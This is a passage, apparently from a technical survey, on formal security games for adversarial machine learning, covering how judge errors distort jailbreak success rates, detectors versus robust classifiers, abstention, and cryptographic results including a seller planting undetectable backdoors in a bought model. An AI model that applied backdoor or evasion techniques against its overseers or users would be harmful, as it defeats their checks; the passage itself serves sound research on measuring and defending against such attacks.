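Comparing attack success rates on two models can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the actual success rate is 50% on each model and the judge correctly judges 80% of the answers from each, but the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge must therefore recognise 76% of successes and wrongly accept 16% of failures on the first model, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

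*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that such errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A truly succeeds 50% of the time and attack B 40%. If the judge correctly labels 80% of A's successes and mislabels 5% of its failures as successes, A's reported rate is 42.5%. If it correctly labels 95% of B's successes and mislabels 20% of its failures, B's reported rate is 50%, which ranks B above A.

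Image classification has this problem too, even though the winning rule only compares two labels. An attack that changes images heavily is more likely to make the stored label wrong, for example by turning a 4 into a 9. The rule therefore has different error rates for heavy and light attacks, which affects any comparison between them.

Researchers can correct for this with a sample of human judgements. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each attack and each target system. If *t* and *f* are known, the estimated true rate is the reported rate minus *f*, divided by *t* − *f*. In their example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for one model and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the other, or 50% for both. The correction becomes unreliable as *t* and *f* get closer, and it is impossible if they are equal, because the judge's verdict then contains no information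 about whether the attack succeeded.

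## When the defender has succeeded: correct answers, detection and usefulness

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game has no separate winning rule for the defender, who wins whenever the attacker loses. A flagged image scores 0 for the attacker, so a defender can win every game by flagging every input, which means making its distinguisher D always output 1. An attacker with an accurate copy of D would never find an image worth sending. This defender avoids mislabelling images only by never labelling any, so it is useless.

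The relative performance score doesn't distinguish D from a perfect classifier, which labels every image correctly whether or not an attacker has altered it. Against D, the expected success rate *a* is 0 because D flags every adversarial image, and the benign baseline *b* is 0 because D flags every benign image too, so the attacker's score is 0² − 0² = 0. The attacker also scores 0 against the perfect classifier. The plain difference *a* − *b* and the share of room left are also 0 in both cases.

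A defender can exploit the same gap less obviously. For example, the ACG attack raised a defended ResNet-18's error rate from 47.08% to 74.34%, for a score of 0.331. If the defender also refused half of all images at random, the two rates would fall to 23.54% and 37.17%. The score would then fall to 0.083, even though the network would be no better and honest users would get answers for only half their images.

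Cryptographers rule out secure but useless ciphers by separately requiring that decryption recover the message. A cipher that encrypts every message as a single zero is perfectly secure in the guessing game, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message, but it fails this requirement. The matching requirement for a defended classifier is *completeness*, which means that the system must still work for honest users when nobody attacks. Later definitions for classifiers and language models include this requirement.

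Usefulness is a rate over many benign inputs, so a single run of a game can't establish it. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's second game, the defender receives benign images, but the game returns 0 for both a correct label and a refusal. To measure usefulness, experimenters would have to record each outcome as correct, wrong or refused. A defence could then count as successful if, for example, attackers get a wrong label on at most 20% of images and honest users get the correct label on at least 90%.

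### Measures of a defence

The table defines five measures and shows how the defender that flags everything does on each.

| Measure | Definition | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | share of unaltered inputs that receive the correct label | 0% |
| Accuracy under attack | share of attacked inputs that receive the correct label | 0% |
| Detection rate | share of attacked inputs that the system flags | 100% |
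| False-alarm rate | share of unaltered inputs that the system flags | 100% |
| Abstention rate | share of all inputs that receive no label | 100% |

The abstention rate depends on what fraction of inputs are attacks. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 10% of inputs are attacks, it abstains on 12.5% of inputs, and 64% of those are attacks. If only 1% of inputs are attacks, it abstains on 5.75%, and about one in seven of those is an attack, so most alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is low.

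Which of two defences ranks higher can depend on the measure. Suppose defence A is an adversarially trained classifier with no detector, and defence B is an ordinary classifier with a detector. A tester sends each 1,000 unaltered photographs and 1,000 attacked ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaltered | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| A, attacked | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| B, unaltered | 860 | 40 | 100 |
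| B, attacked | 50 | 200 | 750 |

The attacker succeeds much less often against B (20%) than against A (50%), but A is much more accurate under attack (50%, against 5% for B). A also has higher benign accuracy, although B gives honest users fewer wrong labels.

To choose between them, the operator has to decide how bad a refusal is. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of *c*. On the attacked photographs, A's total penalty is 500 and B's is 200 + 750*c*, so B is better if *c* is below 0.4. On the unaltered ones, A's total is 100 and B's is 40 + 100*c*, so B is better if *c* is below 0.6. A bank that reads cheques by machine can pass the doubtful ones to a clerk, so its *c* is small, but a car deciding whether to brake has no time to consult a person, so its *c* is larger. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, a 2021 paper, describes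 an older line of research that gives each abstention a small fixed penalty in this way.

Goodfellow suggests choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the mix of clean and attacked inputs that the operator expects, if all errors are equally harmful. He compared an undefended ImageNet model with two defended ones, ALP and M-PGD. ALP beat the undefended model only if attacks made up more than about 7.1% of inputs. M-PGD was more accurate than ALP on clean images but was not the best choice at any share of attacks. He cautions that a vulnerable model may attract more attacks and that a better attack could lower any of the measured accuracies.

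### Correct answers and refusals

A defender can stop an attack by labelling the altered image correctly or by flagging it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game treats these outcomes alike. In the later game by Fenaux and colleagues, the defender's payoff is the share of attacked images that the model labels correctly, and the attacker's payoff is the remaining share. A flag is not a correct label, so flagging an image would count for the attacker under this rule.

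Many researchers turned to detection after failing to build classifiers that answer correctly under attack. Detection looks easier because the defender only has to notice that something is wrong. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten detection methods they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Many of the methods failed even against an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties that the detectors relied on to tell them apart from natural images.

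Their result covered only ten detectors, so a better one might still succeed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) used a cryptography-style reduction to give a more general reason for doubt.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's detector is a classifier that may output ⊥, meaning "rejected", in place of a label. It is robust on an image *x* with correct label *y* if it meets two conditions:

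- it labels the unaltered image *x* as *y*
- for every altered version within distance ε of *x*, it outputs either *y* or ⊥.

The *robust risk with detection* is the share of images on which the detector fails either condition. A detector that rejects everything fails the first condition on every image, so its risk is 100%. Tramèr's definition of success therefore includes usefulness.

The reduction turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows.

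1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. It outputs the label that the detector gives to that image.
3. If the search finds nothing, the classifier outputs a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that *x* is a photograph of a frog, the detector is robust on it at a distance of 8, and an attacker has moved it by at most 4 to make x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label it "frog", because x̂ is within 8 of *x*. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is accepted and is within 4 of x̂. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within 4 of x̂ and therefore within 8 of *x*. The detector either labels such an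 image "frog" or rejects it, and the search returns only accepted images, so the answer is "frog".

The new classifier therefore succeeds against changes of up to ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust to changes of up to ε. The distance halves because the attacker's change and the search each use up to half of ε. The classifier's error rate on unaltered images is no higher than the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

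Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message, so 010 becomes 000.

The reduction specifies exactly how to build a robust classifier, but the search in step 2 takes too much computation to run in practice. For CIFAR-10 photographs and a search distance of 4, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10^2931 images to check. An optimisation method could search faster, but with a neural network as the detector, it isn't guaranteed to find an acceptable image when one exists.

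A reverse reduction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. This search, too, takes a lot of computation. The detector also rejects benign images that lie too close to a boundary between classes, so its benign accuracy can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack. Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a point exists for the usual ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances if pixel values can be fractions, but it may not exist when distance is the number of changed pixels, since no image lies halfway between two that differ in one pixel.

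Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For example, if there is too little data to train any classifier that is robust at distance ε, there is also too little to train any detector that is robust at 2ε. (In applying the reduction to one such limit, the paper prints ε/2, but the argument gives 2ε.) Limits that come from a shortage of computing power don't carry over, because the classifier that the reduction produces needs an enormous amount of computing power.

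### Checking the claims made for detectors

Tramèr uses the reduction mainly to test whether claims are plausible. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% accuracy under attack at a limit of 4/255, so reviewers would doubt a paper that claimed 90%. They should be equally doubtful of a paper that claimed 90% for a detector at 8/255, because the reduction would turn that detector into a 90% classifier at 4/255, though a very slow one.

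He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Most papers did not report robust risk with detection, so he bounded it from above by adding the false-alarm rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which total 44%, so its claimed accuracy with detection was at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% accuracy at half the distance.

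For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier much better than the best at the time. The table shows four of these claims, each with a limit on how much any pixel value can change.

| Dataset | Detector's limit | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
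| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Only the first of these claims is plausible by this test. A claim about handwritten digits was not believable as stated, because it allowed an attacker to change an image by a straight-line distance of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

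Most of the papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. A claim to catch only a listed set of attacks doesn't imply a robust classifier.

Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. A very slow robust classifier would be surprising only if extra computing power doesn't make robustness much easier, and nobody has proved this for photographs. He offers two pieces of evidence that it doesn't. In a fully analysed artificial problem, more robust classification requires more data, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked versions of its own training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new images. However, researchers have constructed other artificial problems in which a robust classifier exists but would take too much computation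 to find.

*Certified* defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given image, fit the predicted factor of two closely. One certified classifier had an accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr partly discounts this match because extra computing power clearly helps with certification. With enough of it, a program could check every image within the limit.

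Detectors can still be useful despite this result. A detector that runs quickly at 8/255 is better than a classifier at 4/255 that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. The reduction also doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because patch size is not a distance in the mathematical sense.

### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Tramèr's attacker must stay close to a real image. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this restriction and lets the attacker submit any input. A classifier that must always answer can't be safe in this setting, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit the same input repeatedly. The classifier therefore has to be able to abstain.

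It also has to see the test inputs, without their labels, before it decides where to abstain. The game runs as follows.

1. The learner receives *n* labelled training examples and chooses a classifier *h* that fits them. There are two possible labels.
2. Nature draws *n* test inputs from the same source as the training examples.
3. The attacker, who knows *h* and the learner's whole method, replaces as many of these inputs as it likes with anything it likes.
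4. The learner sees the resulting batch and decides which inputs to answer and which to reject.

A small example shows why the batch helps. Suppose a number is positive if it lies inside some unknown interval, and the training examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all negative. Any positive interval must then lie in a single gap between neighbouring examples, or beyond one end. The learner tolerates at most five errors. If 400 test inputs fall between 6 and 7, it rejects all of them, because they could all be positive. If three fall between 2 and 3, it labels them negative. It answers only in gaps with at most five test inputs, and at most one gap contains positives, so it makes at most five errors.

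The general algorithm, called Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of rules. It looks for another rule in the class that agrees with *h* on all the training examples but disagrees with *h* on unrejected inputs making up more than a fraction ε of the batch. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two rules disagree, and it repeats the search until no such rule is left. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

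When the algorithm stops, *h* can be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. The true rule agrees with *h* on the training examples, so if *h* made more errors than that, the true rule would have given the algorithm a reason to continue. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many of the original test inputs, which came from the same source.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the errors on the altered batch and the rejections on the original batch are each at most

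ε\* = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, *d* is 2. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, the bound is 7.6%, and it falls to 0.9% with a million of each.

The guarantee limits rejections on the original batch because no limit on the altered one is possible. If the attacker replaces the whole batch with nonsense, the learner should reject all of it. If the attacker replaces 5% of the inputs and ε\* is 1%, the learner rejects at most 6% of the altered batch, and the unaltered inputs it rejects by mistake make up at most 1% of the batch. A learner that rejected everything would make no errors but would exceed the limit on rejections.

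The guarantee, though general, depends on two strong conditions. Some rule in the class must be exactly right, both in training and afterwards. If the best rule errs 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below 10%, up to a constant factor. The class must also be simple compared with the amount of data. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the bound exceeds 100% once the VC dimension *d* passes about 1,500, and a modern image network's VC dimension is far larger. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, a related algorithm kept its accuracy high, and most of the inputs it rejected either came from a simulated spammer, who repeated the classifier's mistakes, or were capital letters that had not appeared in training.

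Goldwasser and colleagues' positive result is compatible with Tramèr's result. His detector must judge each image alone and withstand every alteration within the limit, whereas their learner sees the attack before it decides where to abstain, so the defender in effect moves last. This order suits a service that reviews the day's uploads every night, but not one that must answer each request immediately.

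### When the two sides want different things

So far, every error by the defender has counted as a gain for the attacker. Game theorists call such a game *zero-sum*, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Goodfellow points out that the two sides' interests are often not exact opposites. For example, an intruder trying to fool face recognition at a secure building gains only if the system mistakes them for someone with access, not for another stranger.

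The table gives one possible set of payoffs for such a building.

| Outcome | Intruder | Building's owner |
|---|---|---|
| The system takes the intruder for an employee | +10 | −100 |
| The system takes the intruder for another stranger | 0 | −1 |
| The system refuses entry to a real employee | 0 | −5 |

The payoffs don't sum to zero in any row, and the intruder gains nothing from the owner's losses in the last two rows. A defence that halves total errors could still be a bad choice if it lets more intruders through. The targeted success rate, with employees as the targets, is closer to what this owner needs to know than the untargeted rate.

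An attacker may also want refusals. To paralyse a content filter, an attacker could flood it with images that trigger the detector, so that human reviewers can't keep up. This attacker would lose Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game every time, because every image it sends is flagged.

Zero-sum scoring is still a reasonable starting point if the defender doesn't know what attackers want. If a defence keeps the owner's loss below some level against an attacker who tries to maximise that loss, attackers with the same abilities but different aims can't push the loss above that level either. But the owner may give up accuracy on honest users' inputs to prevent errors that nobody would try to cause.

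### How far defended image models have come

RobustBench is the best record of progress on small perturbations. It reports each model's accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack. In 2018, the adversarially trained network from the original paper on projected gradient descent was 44.04% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. By late 2020, RobustBench's leading model had reached 65.87%.

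*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard as of July 2026. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset, along with the most accurate ordinary model.

| Dataset | Limit | Defended model, unaltered images | Defended model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
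| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The attacks broke about 20% of the CIFAR-10 model's correct answers, 21% of the ImageNet model's and 40% of the CIFAR-100 model's. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All three models date from 2024, and the leaderboard has none newer. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models, but we can't tell which from the leaderboard alone.

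The defence also costs accuracy when nobody attacks. Part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary models use different architectures. When Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. (A wider comparison that includes approximate matches gives 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, but for the leading model it appears to use an ordinary accuracy measured on CIFAR-10.)

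Goodfellow's method gives the share of attacked inputs above which a defended model is worth its lower accuracy on clean inputs. An ordinary network on the 2020 leaderboard got every attacked image wrong. If the same is true of today's best ordinary models, the leading defended model is the better choice when more than about 7% of inputs are attacked on CIFAR-10, or more than about 16% on ImageNet. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally bad and that the attacker can achieve the worst case.

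RobustBench's accuracies under attack may be too high, because AutoAttack misses some errors. The benchmark also accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that defences outside these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without being much more robust. The rule against optimisation loops would exclude the slow classifier from Tramèr's reduction, because it has to search for an acceptable image.

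Three of the detector claims he examined still imply classifiers much more robust than any in the newer leaderboard figures. The two CIFAR-10 claims, at 20/255 and 26/255, imply accuracies of at least 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255, but no listed model exceeds 75.28% even at the easier limit of 8/255. The ImageNet claim implies at least 76% at 5/255, while the best listed model reaches 62.12% at 4/255.

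## What has been proved about such games

Cryptographers use security games because they can prove theorems about them, usually by reduction. Researchers have proved some such theorems about attacks on classifiers, mostly for learning tasks constructed for the purpose.

### Inputs that carry a signature

A certified defence holds however much computing power the attacker has. A cipher offers weaker security, since it relies on the attacker not having time to try every key. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used digital signatures to show that a classifier can be secure in this weaker sense, with adversarial examples that exist but that no efficient attacker can find.

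1. Take any classification problem and a classifier *h* that does well on ordinary inputs but is easy to fool with small changes.
2. Generate a pair of signature keys. The source of the inputs keeps the private key, and everyone else, including the attacker, gets the public one.
3. Attach to each ordinary input *x* a signature on *x*. The correct label stays the same.
4. The new classifier first checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier answers *h*(*x*), and otherwise it rejects the input.

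Suppose *h* mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs. An attacker can easily change *x* into a similar *x′* that fools *h*, but it then needs a valid signature on *x′*. The signer never produced one, so finding one would mean winning the forgery game. A second valid signature on the original *x* would not help, because *h* would give the same answer as before. An efficient attacker therefore can't raise the error rate noticeably above 5% unless it can forge signatures.

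An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one passes the check. With the toy key from earlier, whose modulus is 33, turning the input 2 into a 3 takes at most 33 tries. The signature has to be short compared with the input, because the attacker replaces it and the result must still count as a small change. If the signature were long, the limit on changes could stop the attacker even without cryptography.

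Signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. To get signatures short enough for this construction, Garg and colleagues make the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse.

This is a real security reduction, but the security comes entirely from the signature, and *h* is no more robust than before. If a camera signed its photographs, the signature would reveal any later editing, but not a sticker on a stop sign, because the camera would sign the picture of the altered sign. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) also identifies settings in which efficient attackers do as well as those with unlimited computation, so computational hardness can't help the defender there.

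### Robust classifiers that no learner can find

Computational hardness can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, described learning tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, proved similar results from cryptographic assumptions.

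A simplified task shows how this can happen. Each input contains its label as a single visible bit and an encrypted copy of the label. An error-correcting code protects the copy from small changes. A classifier that reads the visible bit is always right on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can fool it by flipping that bit. A robust classifier also exists, because a program with the secret key could ignore the visible bit and decrypt the copy.

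No efficient learner can find this program, however many examples it has. Anyone with the public key can produce unlimited labelled examples by choosing bits and encrypting them. If an efficient learner could turn these examples into a robust classifier, anyone could use it to decrypt messages. The learned classifier is therefore weak because computing power is limited, even when data is plentiful.

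Degwekar and his co-authors also proved "win-win" results, in which either defenders get efficient robust classifiers or the failure to learn them yields a tool cryptographers can use. The argument is attractive because nobody has to know which case holds. Rabin's signature scheme has a similar property. Either someone finds a fast way to factor large numbers, which would be a major mathematical discovery, or nobody can efficiently forge his signatures on prescribed messages.

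### When the attacker supplies the model

In all the games so far, the defender trains its own model, but a defender who buys one faces a more powerful attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a seller can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient buyer can detect, unless the buyer can break standard encryption. Suppose a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns. The seller could use a secret key to work out how to rewrite the address on any fraudulent return, perhaps shortening "Street" to "St.", so that the model approves the return.

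Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. The method comes from 1980s work on faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts modulo 100 gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58, the user picks a random number, say 41, and asks the program for 27 + 41, then for 58 − 41, and then for the sum of the two answers. If all three answers are right, which happens at least 55% of the time, the result is 85. The user can therefore repeat the process many times with new random numbers and take the most common result, which is almost certainly right, without knowing which inputs are faulty.

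The proofs require the correct labels to have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. They do not cover the labels of photographs, which have no known structure of this kind.

The results also depend on who chooses what. In this game, nature chooses the source of the data and the attacker chooses the input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game that reverses these roles and requires the defender to recover the original model's answer, so its positive and negative results differ.

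### One winner against every opponent

A more general theorem covers every classification task that is easy enough to learn. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025, revised October 2026) ask when the existence of an attack on each model in a class implies that a single attack works on all of them. *Adversarial Example Games* trained a generator to search for such attacks, whereas Gluch and colleagues classify the players by how much they can compute.

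Each player is a circuit whose size, measured in gates, stands for its running time. The game starts with a random draw of a source of inputs and a rule that determines which answers are valid. Neither player sees these directly, but both can draw labelled examples from the source. Without the random draw, the players would have nothing to learn, because a circuit could have the answers built in. There are three kinds of winner.

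| Winner | Order of play |
|---|---|
| Transferable attack | The attacker sends an input without seeing any model. The defender answers it and may flag it. |
| Adversarial defence | The defender publishes a model and a flagging rule. The attacker sends an input, and the published model answers it. |
| Active adversarial defence | The defender publishes a model and a flagging rule. The attacker sends an input, and the defender does further computation before answering. |

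A transferable attack must meet two conditions against every defender up to a stated size:

- *transferability*, meaning that the defender gives a wrong answer at least a stated share of the time
- *indistinguishability*, meaning that the defender flags the attacker's inputs almost exactly as often as natural ones.

Either condition is usually easy to meet alone. An attacker could send strange inputs that no small circuit can answer, but a defender would notice them. Forwarding natural inputs would avoid detection, but the defender would answer them correctly.

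An adversarial defence must have *correctness*, meaning that the published model makes few errors on natural inputs. Against each attacker up to a stated size, it must also have at least one of two properties:

- *robustness*, meaning that the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly
- *distinguishability*, meaning that the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

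An active defence must meet the same conditions, and robustness applies to the answers it computes after seeing the input. Those answers must also be mostly right on natural inputs, a requirement Gluch and colleagues call completeness.

These definitions avoid two problems with Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game. They require indistinguishability against every detector up to a given size, rather than one fixed distinguisher D. They also fix the rule for valid answers before play begins, so an attacker can't declare that a cat is a dog. The attacker sees the model and the flagging rule but not the rule's private random string, which acts as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

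The definition of an adversarial defence doesn't limit false alarms. A rule that flags 40% of natural inputs and 45% of the attacker's could satisfy distinguishability, but it would flag too many natural inputs to be a useful filter.

### A task for each outcome

Gluch and colleagues use ordinary public-key encryption to construct a task that has a transferable attack. A natural input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can learn the task perfectly by copying the visible bit.

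The attacker encrypts one random bit and leaves another random bit unencrypted. The two bits differ half the time, and a model that copies the visible bit is then wrong. A defender that answered correctly noticeably more than half the time, or a detector that recognised mismatched bits, would have to extract information from the ciphertext, and so could win the guessing game for encryption. The attack therefore causes errors almost 50% of the time, which is the most any attack can guarantee with two labels, since a defender can always guess at random.

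The same trick works on any task with two labels. Each natural input gets an encrypted tag that always contains 0, and the correct label is the original one, reversed if the tag contains 1. The tag changes nothing on natural inputs, but an attacker can replace it with an encryption of a random bit. This makes even an easy task vulnerable, because the correct label of an attacked input now depends on a bit that no defender can read.

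Other tasks have a defence that works against attackers of any size. Suppose a number from 0 to 99 is positive if it is at or above an unknown threshold. In the training examples, 10, 20 and 35 are negative and 50 and 70 are positive. These examples don't determine the labels of the numbers from 36 to 49. The defender publishes a model with the threshold set at 36 and flags every number from 36 to 49. The model can be wrong only on these numbers, so the defender flags every mistake an attacker finds. With enough examples, few natural inputs fall in the flagged range.

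### Why the absence of an attack is not yet a defence

A task without a transferable attack doesn't necessarily have an adversarial defence. If no transferable attack exists, then for every attack some defender withstands it, but different attacks may need different defenders. An adversarial defence requires a single defender that withstands every attack.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
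|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | stopped | stopped | succeeds |
| Attack B | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Attack C | stopped | succeeds | stopped |

No attack succeeds against all three defenders, and no defender stops all three attacks, so neither side can guarantee any success with a fixed choice. Both can do better by choosing at random. A defender that plays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability stops each attack two-thirds of the time, and an attacker that plays A, B or C with equal probability beats each defender one-third of the time. These guarantees add up to one, so neither side can guarantee more. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two sides' best guarantees meet in this way in every finite zero-sum game where both sides may choose at random.

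For classification with two labels, Gluch and colleagues use this fact to prove a dichotomy. If circuits of size about √S can learn a task, at least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size about S that wins against every defender smaller than about √S
- an adversarial defence of size about S that wins against every attacker smaller than about √S.

For example, if S is 10²⁴, opponents may have a size of up to about 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithms. The winner therefore needs about a trillion times as much computation as its opponent. (Strictly, the proof guarantees that one of the two works for at least half of all input lengths in the long run, not for every length.)

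### Where the square root comes from

The proof imagines a huge table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each entry is the defender's payoff, which has two parts:

Pr[correct answer] / (1 − c) + (difference in flag rates) / s

The constants *c* and *s* set the strength of the attack that the proof is looking for. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The minimax theorem gives the game a value, which either side can guarantee by choosing its circuit at random.
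2. A result by Lipton and Young (1994) shows that each side can nearly achieve this with an equal mixture of relatively few circuits.
3. If the value is below 1, the attacker's mixture holds the payoff below 1 against every small defender. Both parts of the payoff must then be below 1 (each defender can orient its flags so that the second part isn't negative). With *c* = 0.21 and *s* = 0.02, every defender is right less than 79% of the time, and its flag rates differ by less than two percentage points. The mixture is a transferable attack.
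4. If the value is at least 1, the defender's mixture does well against every small attacker, and the proof turns it into a defence.

The number of circuits in the mixture grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies available to the other side. There are roughly 2^(*m* log *m*) circuits with *m* gates, so the mixture needs about *m* log *m* circuits of *m* gates each. That is about *m*² gates in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is why the proof needs a quadratic gap between the two sides. For example, against opponents with a million gates, the mixture would contain some 20 million circuits of a million gates each, ignoring constant factors.

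Step 4 takes more work because an adversarial defence must publish a model before the attacker moves. The defender keeps the circuit it drew from its mixture private, since the attacker could adapt to it if it were published, and publishes an ordinary learned model *f* instead. Seeing *f* doesn't help the attacker against the private circuit, because the attacker could have trained a model like *f* itself. The flagging rule depends on a private coin toss. On heads, it flags whatever the private circuit flags, and on tails, it flags inputs on which the private circuit and *f* give different labels.

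Suppose the private circuit can't distinguish the attacker's inputs from natural ones. It must then label most of the attacker's inputs correctly, because otherwise its payoff would be too low. If *f* mislabels few of these inputs, it is robust. If it mislabels many, it disagrees with the private circuit more often than on natural inputs, and the second check detects this.

This proves that a winner exists but gives no practical way to find it, since the table has far too many rows and columns to search. It also doesn't show which side wins on a given task. Gluch and colleagues call the result good news either way, because defenders either have a defence or know that trying harder is pointless. The second outcome is useful only if someone can show that it holds, and even then it rules out only defenders smaller than about √S, so a defender with the attacker's budget might still succeed.

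### The earlier result with watermarks

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch, Turan and colleagues, 2024) showed that every learnable classification task has at least one of a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a watermark, which lets whoever trained a model prove that a copy is theirs. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss point out that such a watermark can be turned into a transferable attack, so the earlier theorem already implied that every such task has at least one of an attack or a defence. The earlier theorem's guarantees were much weaker, though, as the table shows for two choices of constants.

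| | Attack: error rate, at least | Attack: difference in flag rates, below | Defence: error rate, below | Defence: difference in flag rates, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier theorem, first choice | 21% | 58 points | 92% | 0.05 points |
| New theorem, first choice | 21% | 2 points | 54% | 0.1 points |
| Earlier theorem, second choice | 10% | 80 points | 44% | 0.0005 points |
| New theorem, second choice | 10% | 1 point | 25% | 0.005 points |

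A defence has to satisfy only one of its two conditions against each attacker, so the last two columns are alternatives.

In the earlier theorem, the attack and defence guarantees depend on the same constant *c*, so strengthening one weakens the other. The attack has an error rate of at least *c* and a flag-rate difference of up to 1 − 2*c*, while the defence has an error rate of up to about 4*c*. If *c* is small, a detector might easily catch the attack. If *c* is near 1/4, the defence may be wrong on almost every attacked input. The new theorem uses separate constants, which gives much better values in the second and third columns.

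The improvement in the last column means little, because under the earlier theorem the user can choose the difference in flag rates, and the bound on the defence's error rate rises by the same amount. With the second choice of constants, choosing a difference of 5 points would raise the bound only from 44% to 49%.

The new guarantees are also modest in absolute terms. With two labels, random guessing is wrong 50% of the time, so an error rate of just under 54% on attacked inputs is hardly reassuring. If the rule flags about half of natural inputs, an operator would need roughly a million inputs from the same attacker to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in flag rates, and about 400 million to detect a difference of 0.005 points. The theorem itself covers a game with a single attack input.

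### Tasks with many valid answers

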